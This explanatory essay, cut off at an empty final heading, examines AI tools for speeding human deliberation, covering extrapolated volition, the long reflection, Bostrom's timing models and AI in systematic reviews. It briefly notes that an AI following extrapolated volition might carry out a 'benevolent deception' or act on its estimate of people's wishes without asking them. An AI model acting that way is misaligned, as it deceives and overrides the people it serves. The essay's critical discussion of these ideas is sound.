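# Using AI to Speed Up Human Deliberation

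## Why people's own reflection is slow, and what AI is proposed to change

AI-assisted deliberation uses artificial intelligence to help people reach considered decisions sooner than they could unaided, while leaving the decisions to them. Its proponents want to use it for choices that must be made before the people concerned have had time to think. For example, the Cuban Missile Crisis began in October 1962, when President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and his advisers argued in private for about six days before he announced a naval blockade, and the public, whose lives were at stake, had no part in the argument. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and one of those advisers, later wrote that with only twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

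*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines the history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. If people also thought ten times faster, history would take the same course in a tenth of the time. But human thought, conversation and learning are hard to speed up, so the paper also imagines a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Leaders would have less time to understand each new development and would be under more pressure to act on it. Forethought expects AI to produce something like this by automating research.

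Reflection is slow even when nothing around it speeds up. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on possible decision tools, gives several reasons why people decide less well than they could: learning takes effort, attention is scarce, gathering and combining the relevant information takes a lot of work, and pressure pushes people into choices that don't reflect their considered values. Members of a group also have to hear one another out, and institutions such as legislatures work to fixed timetables. AI could plausibly make information easier to find, but it can do much less about a person's limited attention or a parliament's calendar. The 2025 paper acknowledges that even with superintelligent advisors, good decisions would still have to wait for human brains and institutional schedules. How much of this delay would remain matters a great deal to the proposal, and the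 next section discusses it.

### Two ways to act on considered values

Suppose a decision ought to rest on what people would want after careful thought, and they haven't done the thinking yet. One option, called reflective idealization, is to estimate what they would conclude and act on that estimate. The other is to let them do the thinking.

The best-known plan for the first is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in an obvious sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second want Fred's volition. The plan extends this idea to everyone by having a superintelligent AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished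 they were and had grown up farther together. The AI would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

"Thought faster" is the part that deals with time. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, this person would see and prefer a simpler way with three ropes and a teddy bear. An AI that can predict this preference can act on it without waiting a week for the person to work it out.

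So idealization removes the delay, but the result depends on an estimate that the person may be unable to check. Yudkowsky measured this difficulty by what he called distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would agree about box B as soon as he heard where the diamond was, but at long distance he would not understand the wish attributed to him. Yudkowsky wanted such distant wishes to serve more as warnings than as instructions. He also wanted a young AI to stop and call a programmer, instead of guessing, when the extrapolation became too chaotic.

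Yudkowsky's rule for human helpers was much stricter. They should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision is final. Yudkowsky gave two reasons: people extrapolate badly, and they are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He thought a superintelligence would need different precautions. But the first reason also applies to any AI system whose estimates nobody can verify, which is a fair reason to hold an ordinary AI assistant to the same rule as a human friend.

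More recent work on what goals to give AI raises other doubts. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of aligning AI with people's aspirations, points out that the method makes correctness depend on what humanity would want, and so "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem". It adds that an AI following the method would carry out a benevolent deception if it concluded that idealized humanity would approve. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. If there are several endpoints, the AI has to make a choice among them that was supposed to belong to the people.

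Reflecting for themselves takes people longer than having an AI predict what they would conclude, but it lets them object along the way and explain at the end why they hold their view. A prediction, even an accurate one, doesn't let them do either.

### The long reflection, and the objection that there is no time for it

The most ambitious proposal for giving people time to think is the long reflection, which the philosopher Toby Ord set out in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then take its time to work out what it really wants from the future before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. Ord suggested spending centuries or more on this. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) collects other estimates, which run to tens of thousands of years and even a million.

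The argument for waiting rests on past moral errors. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that sixty years ago they would have taken segregation. Those societies also thought they had no grave errors left to find. The argument assumes only that careful thought tends to improve decisions, not that objective moral truth exists.

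The economist Robin Hanson thinks the plan would be both unworkable and dangerous. He argues, in passages excerpted in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, that irreversible change is too common for a society to isolate. Many small local choices move together, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would require something like a world government. People would also get used to a static world of discussion and come to think it proper, and if ending it took a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

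One participant in the discussion answered that a long reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse, as long as it ruled out those that are irreversible even in principle. That helps, but the line is difficult to draw, since almost anything short of extinction can be reversed with enough effort and resources. Another participant asked how a society could keep funding research into Alzheimer's disease while forbidding, for thousands of years, any treatment that extended life past 120. People want such things for themselves and will not wait until philosophers have finished reflecting.

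Competition makes waiting harder still. A state or company that stops to think while its rivals carry on may have little influence left by the time it decides. The decisions may also arrive too soon. Forethought's 2025 paper says that rapid AI progress would raise questions in quick succession, including questions about new weapons, the legal standing of digital minds and claims to resources in space, and that by default "we simply won't have time for extended deliberation".

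Ord later described the long reflection more loosely than the version Hanson attacked. In a reply to Wei Dai, in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord describes it as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have improved morality over thousands of years, and is wary of attempts to formalise it. This version does not need a frozen world, so most of Hanson's objection does not apply to it. The objection from urgency still applies, because there is no particular reason to expect a process running at its historical pace to reach a view before the choice is due.

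*For A Deep Reflection* suggests that once AI can do intellectual work cheaply and in bulk, AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than unaided humans could in a thousand. The difficulty is what "assisted" means. If people use the AI's work to think better, they might make a lot of progress in those few years and still understand their conclusions. If the AI does the thinking and gives them a result, they save the time only by skipping the reflection, and the outcome is hard to distinguish from reflective idealization. One reader of the essay also worried that long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless people keep testing them against the world, which takes time however fast the reasoning is.

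Dai doubts that lack of time is the main problem. He thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, don't realise how bad they are, and fall easily for flattery and plausible argument. He chose these flaws because they look hard to fix even with AI's help. Ord replied that fixing them would be part of the long reflection, so the two disagree less than it first appears. But Dai's point is still an objection to any proposal that promises only speed. People who are easy to mislead could simply reach wrong conclusions sooner, so any trial of these tools has to assess the quality of the thinking as well as the hours saved.

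### Deliberating faster, or not deliberating

A nurse might have one week to accept or refuse a job in another city. She needs to compare the pay with the rents, find out about schools, ask herself how much she minds living far from her mother, and talk it over with her husband. If she weighs all this, comes to her own conclusion and can say why she holds it, she has genuinely deliberated, even though she took facts and arguments from other people, as everyone does.

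Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take a job that would mean moving her family. An AI system sets out the rents and school places in a few minutes and asks her what she would miss most after a year away. This is acceleration, because she still does the judging but finishes in two evenings instead of a week. If she instead pastes in the offer, asks whether to take it, and signs when the system answers "yes", this is substitution, because she has adopted its conclusion without forming a judgment of her own. The job may be the right one in both cases, but only in the first could she give her husband her own reasons for moving.

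Many real cases fall between the two. She might read the recommendation first, go through its reasons, reject one of them and accept the offer anyway. She has deliberated, though seeing the "yes" early may have influenced her more than she realizes. A later section looks at how one could tell. Substitution isn't always a mistake, either. She would lose nothing by letting a route planner choose her train to the interview. People who want to do their own reflecting usually care about it when the answer depends on their values or the decision is hard to reverse.

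Substitution also differs from reflective idealization, although both use a machine's conclusion in place of a person's. The nurse asked for advice and could have ignored it, whereas under idealization a system acts on its estimate of what she would conclude, without needing to ask her.

### Where the proposal came from

*Project ideas*, Lukas Finnveden's list of work worth doing before AI transforms the world, argued that advanced AI would greatly reduce the effort needed for high-quality investigation. Society can already agree on questions where the evidence is overwhelming, and easier investigation could produce equally strong evidence on much harder questions. Finnveden also suggested tools for individual thinkers. An AI could search a person's stated views for contradictions, point out where a common bias might be at work, or show how someone of a different ideology would take an argument.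 But he warned that once AI can make all the decisions, people's own habits of thought could decay without reducing their influence, which would leave them with no reason to notice.

"AI for epistemics" is the usual name for work on AI tools that help people find out what is true and decide well, though some call it AI for human reasoning. Finnveden's follow-up essay, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), divides this work into two kinds. One is to improve AI's ability to find out what is true faster than its other abilities grow. The other is to help people learn what AI discovers and trust it as much as it deserves. Most of the essay concerns factual questions, but it also describes how better knowledge could help moral deliberation. People could picture the real consequences of a principle, forecast which ways of deliberating will go wrong, and learn which moral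 disagreements have factual causes.

In its 2025 paper, Forethought then included decision-making tools among its preparations for rapid AI progress, reasoning that some of the hard choices will come before anyone has a superintelligence fit to handle them. That October, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the research-tool company Elicit, gave the talk behind Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* He suggested that once AI was doing much of the work of AI research, superintelligence might be only six to twelve months away, though he put a question mark after the figure. He did not claim to know the answer to the question in the title. In 2026 Forethought turned to designs for such tools and to how AI advisers should behave. Its tentative note on behaviour, *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), starts from the fact that people increasingly turn to AI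 for advice.

### Four steps a tool might shorten

People deliberate by gathering evidence, thinking it through, settling their disagreements and deciding. Separating these four steps is useful because the proposed tools work on different ones. The steps don't always happen in order. After talking with her husband, for example, the nurse may well go back and look up train fares.

*Design Sketches* proposes deep briefing to help people gather evidence. An AI system summarizes the considerations and trade-offs in a decision, which would take a team of analysts days, and the user can ask for more detail on any point. The same note describes reflection scaffolding, in which the AI helps the user think the decision through. It acts as a patient coach that asks probing questions, pushes back where that would help, and leaves the conclusion to the user. An AI mediator is meant to help groups resolve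 disagreements. In the small-scale version that Stuhlmüller described, it talks to every member of a group in parallel, so that the loudest no longer get most of the attention, and passes relevant information between them until they find something they can all accept.

If people are to keep the judgment, a tool should do the least at the deciding step. An AI advisor can say what it would choose and why, and a good one might spare its users a serious mistake. *Design Sketches* says the ideal is often to inform people properly rather than "outsource our decisions entirely". The earlier steps need watching too, because a briefing can omit the fact that would have changed the nurse's mind, and a coach can ask leading questions.

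## What delay costs and how much of it tools could remove

Whether it is worth waiting while people think depends on how much each year of delay loses and how many mistakes a year of thinking prevents. If delay does almost no harm, people don't need tools to speed up their thinking, but if it does great harm, a tool that halves the time may still leave the process too slow. Estimates of the harm differ enormously, mostly because people disagree about whose losses to count.

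### Counting everyone who might ever live

The largest estimate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so until humanity settles other star systems, energy that could have supported people is wasted. In his more cautious calculation, Bostrom assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies has 10 trillion stars and that each could sustain about 10 billion humans. On those figures, humanity loses more than 10 trillion possible lives with every second of delay.

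Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically affect last for years or decades. Even a delay of ten million years would use up only 1% of a billion-year span. So for someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a wait of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, the delay from Ord's long reflection looks small, since even a thousand years of reflection would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one chance in a million.

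*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the view that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing policy or medicine, and traces that view to this essay. One weakness of the longtermist argument is that a long wait doesn't lower the risk by itself. People have to use the time to avoid mistakes, and a war or a pandemic could end the reflection before it reached a conclusion.

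### Counting only people now alive

The same essay noted that the answer changes for anyone who gives weight only to existing people, because those people may die during the delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works through this case in detail and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% of them die each year. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, which is more than 40.

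Bostrom then allows for waiting, assuming that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying of ordinary causes. For a starting risk of 20%, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best wait of zero if research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, eight months at 10%, 2.6 years at 50%, and under ten months at 99%. Waiting achieves little when research is slow, and when research is very fast, a short wait removes most of the risk.

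These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The eight-month wait, for example, assumes a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. If people care 3% less about each further year into the future, the wait grows to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, there is no wait. If people also value additional years less the more of them they already have, the wait is about 1.1 years. With all three adjustments and a starting risk of 50%, the best policy is to wait 8.4 years and then launch with about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

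A more detailed version allows the speed of safety research to vary. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing there, often for months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Public reflection may work similarly, since people can usually weigh an actual proposal better than a hypothetical one. But the pressure to act is also likely to be greatest at that stage, so faster deliberation would help most then.

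Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. One resembles Hanson's worry about reflection that never ends. If the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few more decades will always suit them, and their successors may feel the same. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### What the short waits leave out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objects that this calculation ignores future generations, whom many living people, himself included, care about. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the bargain. He expects that most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

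A defender of the calculation could answer that people are confused about what they want, and that their true preferences are closer to Bostrom's. Häggström calls this answer, a form of reflective idealization, a kind of paternalism. He wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. If consent matters, the time people spend understanding the choice is part of what makes the choice legitimate, and calculating the best date for them can't replace that time.

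Jan Kulveit raised a related point in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. People want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand, but a count of life-years leaves most of this out. Kulveit thought the surgery comparison left out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the existing-people view all things considered and was examining one part of a complicated ethics at a time. He added that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs could inform it.

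Other participants pointed out that medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom tests a large fall in ordinary death rates and gets longer pauses, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. Another commenter changed the basic model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this change roughly doubles the optimal wait, from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

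### A worked illustration

Bostrom's paper also summarizes a timing model that Binder published in 2021. In this model, humanity faces a background danger for as long as it waits and a one-off danger when it launches superintelligence. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background danger lowers the chance of surviving until then. The best time to launch is when these two proportions are equal.

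The same reasoning fits any large decision that becomes safer with thought. The numbers below are an illustration, and none of them is a measurement. Suppose that waiting loses value at a rate m a year, that deciding immediately would carry a chance P0 of a ruinous mistake, and that deliberation shrinks this chance at a rate k a year. The expected value of deciding after t years, as a share of the most anyone could hope for, is

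V(t) = exp(−mt) × (1 − P0 exp(−kt)).

The first factor is what remains after the cost of delay, and the second is the chance of avoiding the mistake. If P is the chance of a mistake that still remains, a little more waiting gains value in proportion to kP and loses it in proportion to m(1 − P). People should stop when these are equal, which happens when P has fallen to m/(m + k). This gives a best wait of

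t* = ln(P0(m + k)/m) / k,

or zero if that is negative. The table takes P0 as 0.2 and m as 0.01, so that the chance of a mistake starts at 20% and each year of waiting costs about 1% of the value. Deciding immediately is worth 0.80.

| Speed of deliberation (k) | Best wait | Chance of a mistake at that point | Value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.6 years | 17% | 0.80 |
| 0.15 | 7.8 years | 6% | 0.87 |
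| 0.5 | 4.6 years | 2% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.9 years | 0.2% | 0.99 |

Faster deliberation lengthens the pause: tripling its speed, k, from 0.05 to 0.15 more than doubles the wait. At the slower speed, the first year of thought removes about one percentage point of risk and loses about 0.8 of a point of value, so waiting is barely worthwhile. The whole 3.6-year pause raises the value by less than half a point, and if k were below 0.04, it would be better not to wait at all. At the higher speed, the first year removes nearly three points of risk for the same loss, so people have good reason to continue until much less risk is left, which takes longer.

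The optimal wait peaks at about eight years, when k is near 0.12. Speeding up deliberation beyond that point shortens the wait, because people finish the useful thinking sooner. Bostrom's tables show the same rise and fall.

So an institution that used a better tool only to finish earlier could miss part of the benefit. Suppose k triples. If the institution does the same amount of thinking in a third of the time, the value rises from 0.80 to 0.82. If it keeps its old timetable and thinks more, the value rises to 0.85, and if it extends the pause to 7.8 years, the value rises to 0.87. A tool that makes reflection more productive can therefore strengthen the case for a longer pause, at least when the people deciding can choose the date.

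### When the tool brings errors of its own

The table assumes that a tool changes only the speed of deliberation. A tool might also mislead its users in ways they never notice, as a later section explains. Suppose it adds a fixed chance of a ruinous mistake that further reflection can't remove. Tripling k from 0.05 raises the value by a little over six points, and an added risk of about seven percentage points cancels that gain. (The risk has to be slightly larger than the gain because it only affects the value that remains after the wait.) If the added risk is higher than that, people would do better to deliberate slowly without the tool.

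A faster tool can add more error and still break even, but only up to a limit. With k at 0.5, ten times the unaided speed, the break-even error is about 14 points. Even an infinitely fast tool could not make up for 20 points of added error, because deciding immediately without any tool carries the same risk. Developers who want to show that a tool is worth using therefore have to measure its undetected errors as carefully as its speed.

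### When the date is fixed

People often can't choose how long to wait before deciding. If the people in the illustration have to decide after one year, the chance of a mistake is 19% when k is 0.05, 12% when k is 0.5 and about 0.1% when k is 5. The tool's only benefit in this case is a better decision, because the date is fixed.

The economist Li Gan, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), studies a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly chance of an AI catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival can't take the lead. In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, so the regulator has 30 months in all. Safety research must halve the danger almost six times. At 2.9 months per halving, this takes about 17 months even if all computing power goes to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive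 as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises.

Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The assumed figure rests on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts about AI. Nobody has measured the k in the illustration either. Researchers can time how much faster people finish a task with AI, as later sections describe, but k depends on how many ruinous mistakes the extra thinking prevents. That is much harder to observe, especially for decisions people make only once.

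### The part that tools cannot shorten

A tool that does its own job ten times faster rarely makes the whole process ten times faster. Suppose a deliberation lasts 24 months and 60% of that time goes to work that AI can speed up, such as searching for evidence and drafting options. This compressible share comes to 14.4 months. The other 9.6 months might go to public hearings, waiting for a board to meet, and letting people get used to an unwelcome idea.

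If the compressible part runs ten times faster, it shrinks to 1.4 months and the whole process takes 11. If it takes no time, 9.6 months remain. So speeding up that part tenfold makes the whole process a little over twice as fast, and no tool of this kind can make it more than two and a half times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. In general, if c is the compressible share and s is how many times faster the tool makes it, a process that used to take T now takes T × (1 − c + c/s).

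Once a tool is fast, applying it to more of the process saves more time than making it faster. If the compressible share rose from 60% to 80%, the tenfold tool would shorten the process to 6.7 months. With the share at 60%, even an infinitely fast tool would leave it at 9.6 months. An institution could increase the share by changing its procedures, for instance by having its board meet when the material is ready instead of once a quarter.

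The same limit applies to the earlier table. If k rises in proportion to the speed of the whole process, the tenfold tool raises it from 0.05 to about 0.11, and even an infinitely fast tool raises it only to 0.125. The value would then stay below 0.86, so no tool could achieve the results in the table's lower rows. Tripling k would require at least two thirds of the process to be compressible.

### Reforming how the United States allocates kidneys

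Few real deliberations are documented well enough to examine which parts a tool could have shortened. One exception is the reform of the United States' rules for matching kidneys from deceased donors with patients. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) praises the reform for its public consultations and says its only serious limitation was that it took 20 years.

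That figure appears to be too high. It draws on a book by the scholar David Robinson, and Stanford HAI's *Voices in the Code*, a page about the book, dates the process from 2004 to 2014. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), a report of a talk by Robinson, says the process began in 2003 and the new system arrived in late 2014. The count could also start in 2000, when a federal rule required the network that allocates organs to balance efficient use with fair access. The reform therefore took about 11 years, or 14 from the federal rule.

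Under the old rules, a kidney from a young donor could go to an older patient with few years left to live, while a young patient might receive an old kidney and later need another transplant. Each year of delay therefore lost years of life that better matching would have saved. But the first proposals to replace the rules also had serious faults.

The committee in charge spent about three years modelling some 30 sets of rules and arrived at a formula meant to gain the most years of life from the available kidneys. The formula did this in simulations, but it put older patients and people with diabetes at a severe disadvantage and was hard to explain to patients. People at a public forum in January 2009 strongly opposed it.

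The committee next proposed to match most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. It published the idea without much explanation, and some groups wrongly believed it would shut out patients above a certain age. Federal officials objected that using age so directly could break the law against age discrimination. The committee settled on scores for how long each kidney would probably work and how long each patient would probably live, with age as only one of several factors. The kidneys likely to last longest go first to the patients likely to live longest, and waiting time still matters most for the other kidneys.

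Eliminating the time spent on modelling, the most obvious use of AI, would still have left about eight of the eleven years. A tool might have saved more time by helping the committee avoid a failed proposal. The age discrimination law was already in force, so an AI system that checked each draft for legal problems could plausibly have found the objection before publication. A briefing that answered patients' questions might also have corrected the belief that older people would lose all access, provided patients trusted the organization that supplied it.

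Hearing from patients is harder to speed up. Stanford HAI describes a patient with an inherited kidney disease whose healthy habits had kept their kidneys working for longer. The patient argued that a rule favouring the young would punish them for this, because they would be older when they needed a transplant. An AI system might have thought of this argument, and it could certainly have collected testimony from far more people at once. But patients also wanted a say in rules that would decide whether they lived, and an AI that supplied their arguments would have saved time by excluding them.

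The documents also left out some things that mattered. Robinson studied the medical literature, the statutes and the policy papers, but a few minutes' talk with people who had been involved still changed his perspective. A briefing based only on the written record might have missed what he learned from them.

Some of the delay came more from opposition than from missing information. The committee's first plan would have shared kidneys more widely across the country, reducing large differences in waiting times between regions, but the committee dropped it after wide opposition. The committee lacked the agreement of people who expected to lose by the change, and an AI briefing on regional unfairness would have told members only what they already knew. The allocation network redrew its boundaries only after a patient who needed a lung sued it in 2017.

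Some evidence also becomes available only after a decision. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* raises the possibility that middle-aged recipients account for a disproportionate share of the excess deaths since the change. Better simulations might have predicted this in 2009, but researchers could confirm it only by following patients for years after transplant.

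## Gathering and checking evidence faster

The time people spend gathering evidence is easier to measure than the time they spend thinking, and medicine has some of the best measurements. Doctors who write a treatment guideline usually start from a systematic review, which collects all the relevant studies on a question and combines their findings. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) note in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* that a review often takes more than a year, by which time some of its evidence may be out of date. Reviewers also make errors in about 15% of the data items they copy out of studies, though most of these errors are minor.

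Estimates of how much time AI could save vary widely. Academics at Oxford and Imperial College London estimate that it could make the work nearly 20 times faster, with people still overseeing it, according to Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026). A UK government comparison found that AI saved less than a quarter of the time. The saving depends largely on which steps the tools handle and how much checking their output needs.

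### From search to summary

A review begins with a search, and reviewers may never learn of a study it misses. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, allows language models to help with first drafts of a search but not to design the final one unsupervised. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, ran four widely available tools sixteen times and compared the results with a librarian's list. Plain-language questions often returned too few papers, and those papers overlapped little with the librarian's. Formal queries, with terms joined by AND and OR, worked better, but repeated runs still returned different sets of papers. Purpose-built systems can do well at this step. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, which tested one against published reviews, reports that its searches found 95% of the relevant papers on average.

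Elicit, the research tool mentioned earlier, first prompts the user to specify which sources and outcomes matter. It then generates a plan for where to search, what data to extract and how to group the results, and presents the results in a table. Users can inspect the process that produced the table and click any entry to see the quotation behind it. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of research on such tools, lists comparisons in which a larger share of Elicit's results was relevant than in a full search, but Elicit missed more of the relevant studies. Those omissions may be acceptable for a quick overview, but they are risky when one missing study could change the answer.

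Reviewers then screen the results, keeping the studies that meet the review's criteria. Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies they keep, and specificity is the share of ineligible ones they discard. otto-SR, a system from a team at the University of Toronto, reached 96.7% sensitivity and 97.9% specificity, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for pairs of people. If a search returned 10,000 records and 100 were eligible, otto-SR would keep about 97 of the 100 and a human pair about 82. Each would also keep around 200 ineligible records.

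Developers can make a screening tool miss fewer eligible studies by letting it keep more ineligible ones. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, a report on a two-year research programme, describes a tool whose developers set it to keep anything doubtful. When it screened full papers, it found at least 99% of the eligible studies but discarded only 6–22% of the ineligible ones, so people would still have to read most of the papers it should have removed.

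The next step is data extraction, in which reviewers copy out details such as the number of patients and the size of the effect. otto-SR got 93.1% of these right and the human researchers 79.7%. In the two-year programme, the tool's entries were almost always accurate, but it typically left out about 8% of the data. It omitted more when a study had several subgroups, a lot of data or findings that were not statistically significant. Leaving out non-significant findings could be particularly harmful, because it makes treatments look better than they are.

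Reviewers also judge each study's risk of bias, for example whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference ratings, otto-SR scored 0.98 on the standard checklist for randomized trials, 0.95 on the one for observational studies and 0.74 on the one for diagnostic tests. ChatGPT-o3, a general-purpose chatbot, was less dependable. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) judged it unsuitable as the only assessor after finding that it rated more trials as high-risk than human reviewers did.

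Finally, someone has to combine the results and write them up. A model might turn "the drug lowered blood pressure in these patients" into "the drug lowers blood pressure", a much broader claim, and a reader who sees only the summary would have no way to notice. *ARISMA* cites research in which AI summaries of science were nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralize.

People can check a system's work much more easily when it keeps good records. *ReviewPilot* (2026) describes a system that gives a reason for every screening decision and links every extracted value to a passage in the source. *PARIS* (Cruz, 2026) presents a similar system. Cruz recommends it for mapping a field and writing first drafts, and tells users to "audit the artifacts, not the summaries", which means inspecting the lists, decisions and data that the system produced along the way.

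### otto-SR and the twelve Cochrane reviews

Cochrane is an international network known for rigorous systematic reviews. Cao's May 2026 conference abstract, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reported that otto-SR had reproduced and updated a whole issue of Cochrane reviews in two days. The 12 reviews involved 146,276 citations, and the team estimated that the same work would take people about 12 work-years. The latest version of the preprint, which has the same title, drops both time figures and the phrase "superhuman performance" from its abstract. It adds the bias ratings and reports that two people reviewed every discrepancy between otto-SR's results and the originals.

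otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, where the original authors had found 64, and in a typical review it wrongly excluded none. Some of the extra studies may simply be newer, since the team was updating the reviews as well as repeating them. After people had checked the system's work, the combined results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. So in a quarter of the reviews, the update changed whether the evidence showed a clear effect.

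The scores for screening and extraction came from separate tests against graduate-level researchers. In the screening test, the AI and the researchers worked through 32,357 citations from five reviews, and a decision counted as correct if it matched the original reviewers' final decision. This standard is reasonable, but if the original reviewers missed a study, anyone who found it would be marked wrong. The extraction test used 4,495 data points from 495 studies. It was the stronger test because adjudicators settled the right answers without knowing where each value had come from.

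The size of otto-SR's apparent lead also depends on which people it is compared with. The human researchers in its data extraction test were right 79.7% of the time. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial inside six ongoing reviews, where accuracy was 89.0% for people working alone and 91.0% for an AI whose work a person then checked. The two trials used different studies and rules, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the second suggests a much smaller advantage over experienced reviewers. All these systems used models that are now old (the UBC Wiki lists GPT-4.1 and o3-mini for otto-SR), and current models may do better.

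Justin Clark of Bond University in Australia was at first excited by the otto-SR preprint, until he saw that "it only does two of the big tasks of a review". *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025), citing a report in *Nature*, relates his objection that otto-SR did not design the review, search for studies, assess bias, analyse the data or write up the results. The latest version covers bias, but most of his objection still applies. Clark expected tools to add studies to existing reviews automatically within a couple of years, but thought that producing a review from scratch would take longer. Reproducing a Cochrane review is easier than producing a new one because the original authors have already chosen the question and the criteria.

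### How much time a whole review saves

The UK government's *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* timed two versions of a literature review, one with AI tools and one without. The AI-assisted version took 90.5 hours, 23% less than the 117.75 hours the other took. AI cut the time for analysing the selected papers by 56%, but choosing those papers took 14 hours with AI and 10 without. The smaller saving overall is an example of the limit from Amdahl's law described in the previous section, though a single pair of reviews can't show what is typical.

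In the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, AI saved a median of 41 minutes of data extraction per study. At that rate, it would save about seven hours on a review of ten studies, which is useful but small compared with a review process that often lasts a year. The share of major errors was nearly the same, at 2.5% with AI and 2.7% without.

Cochrane is now running a larger trial called CESAR, which tests tools on reviews that its authors are updating anyway. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes a plan to compare people working alone, people working with AI and AI working alone, across 10 to 15 reviews. The time recorded for each task will include the time someone spends verifying the output. The researchers will run the fully automated tasks ten times in a day to see whether the results stay the same. They can drop a tool that performs badly and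 add a new one without restarting the trial.

CESAR will drop any tool that finds fewer than 80% of the eligible studies in screening, or fewer than 90% of the data items in extraction. Stricter limits allow for statistical uncertainty. In the earlier trial, people working with AI found 89.4% of the data items and people working alone found 86.5%, so if the two trials count items in the same way, both groups would have missed the 90% threshold. The thresholds come largely from surveys of users, who seem to expect more of AI than human reviewers achieve.

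Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. otto-SR and Elicit applied but were not chosen. RTI International, one of Gartlehner's institutions, has invested in Nested Knowledge, as disclosed in the trial. In September, Cochrane (2026) expected findings later in the year. According to Tahmasebi and colleagues, most reviewers have already tried automation, but many abandon the tools, mainly because they don't know how well the tools work. The findings should help with this problem.

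### Briefings for a single decision

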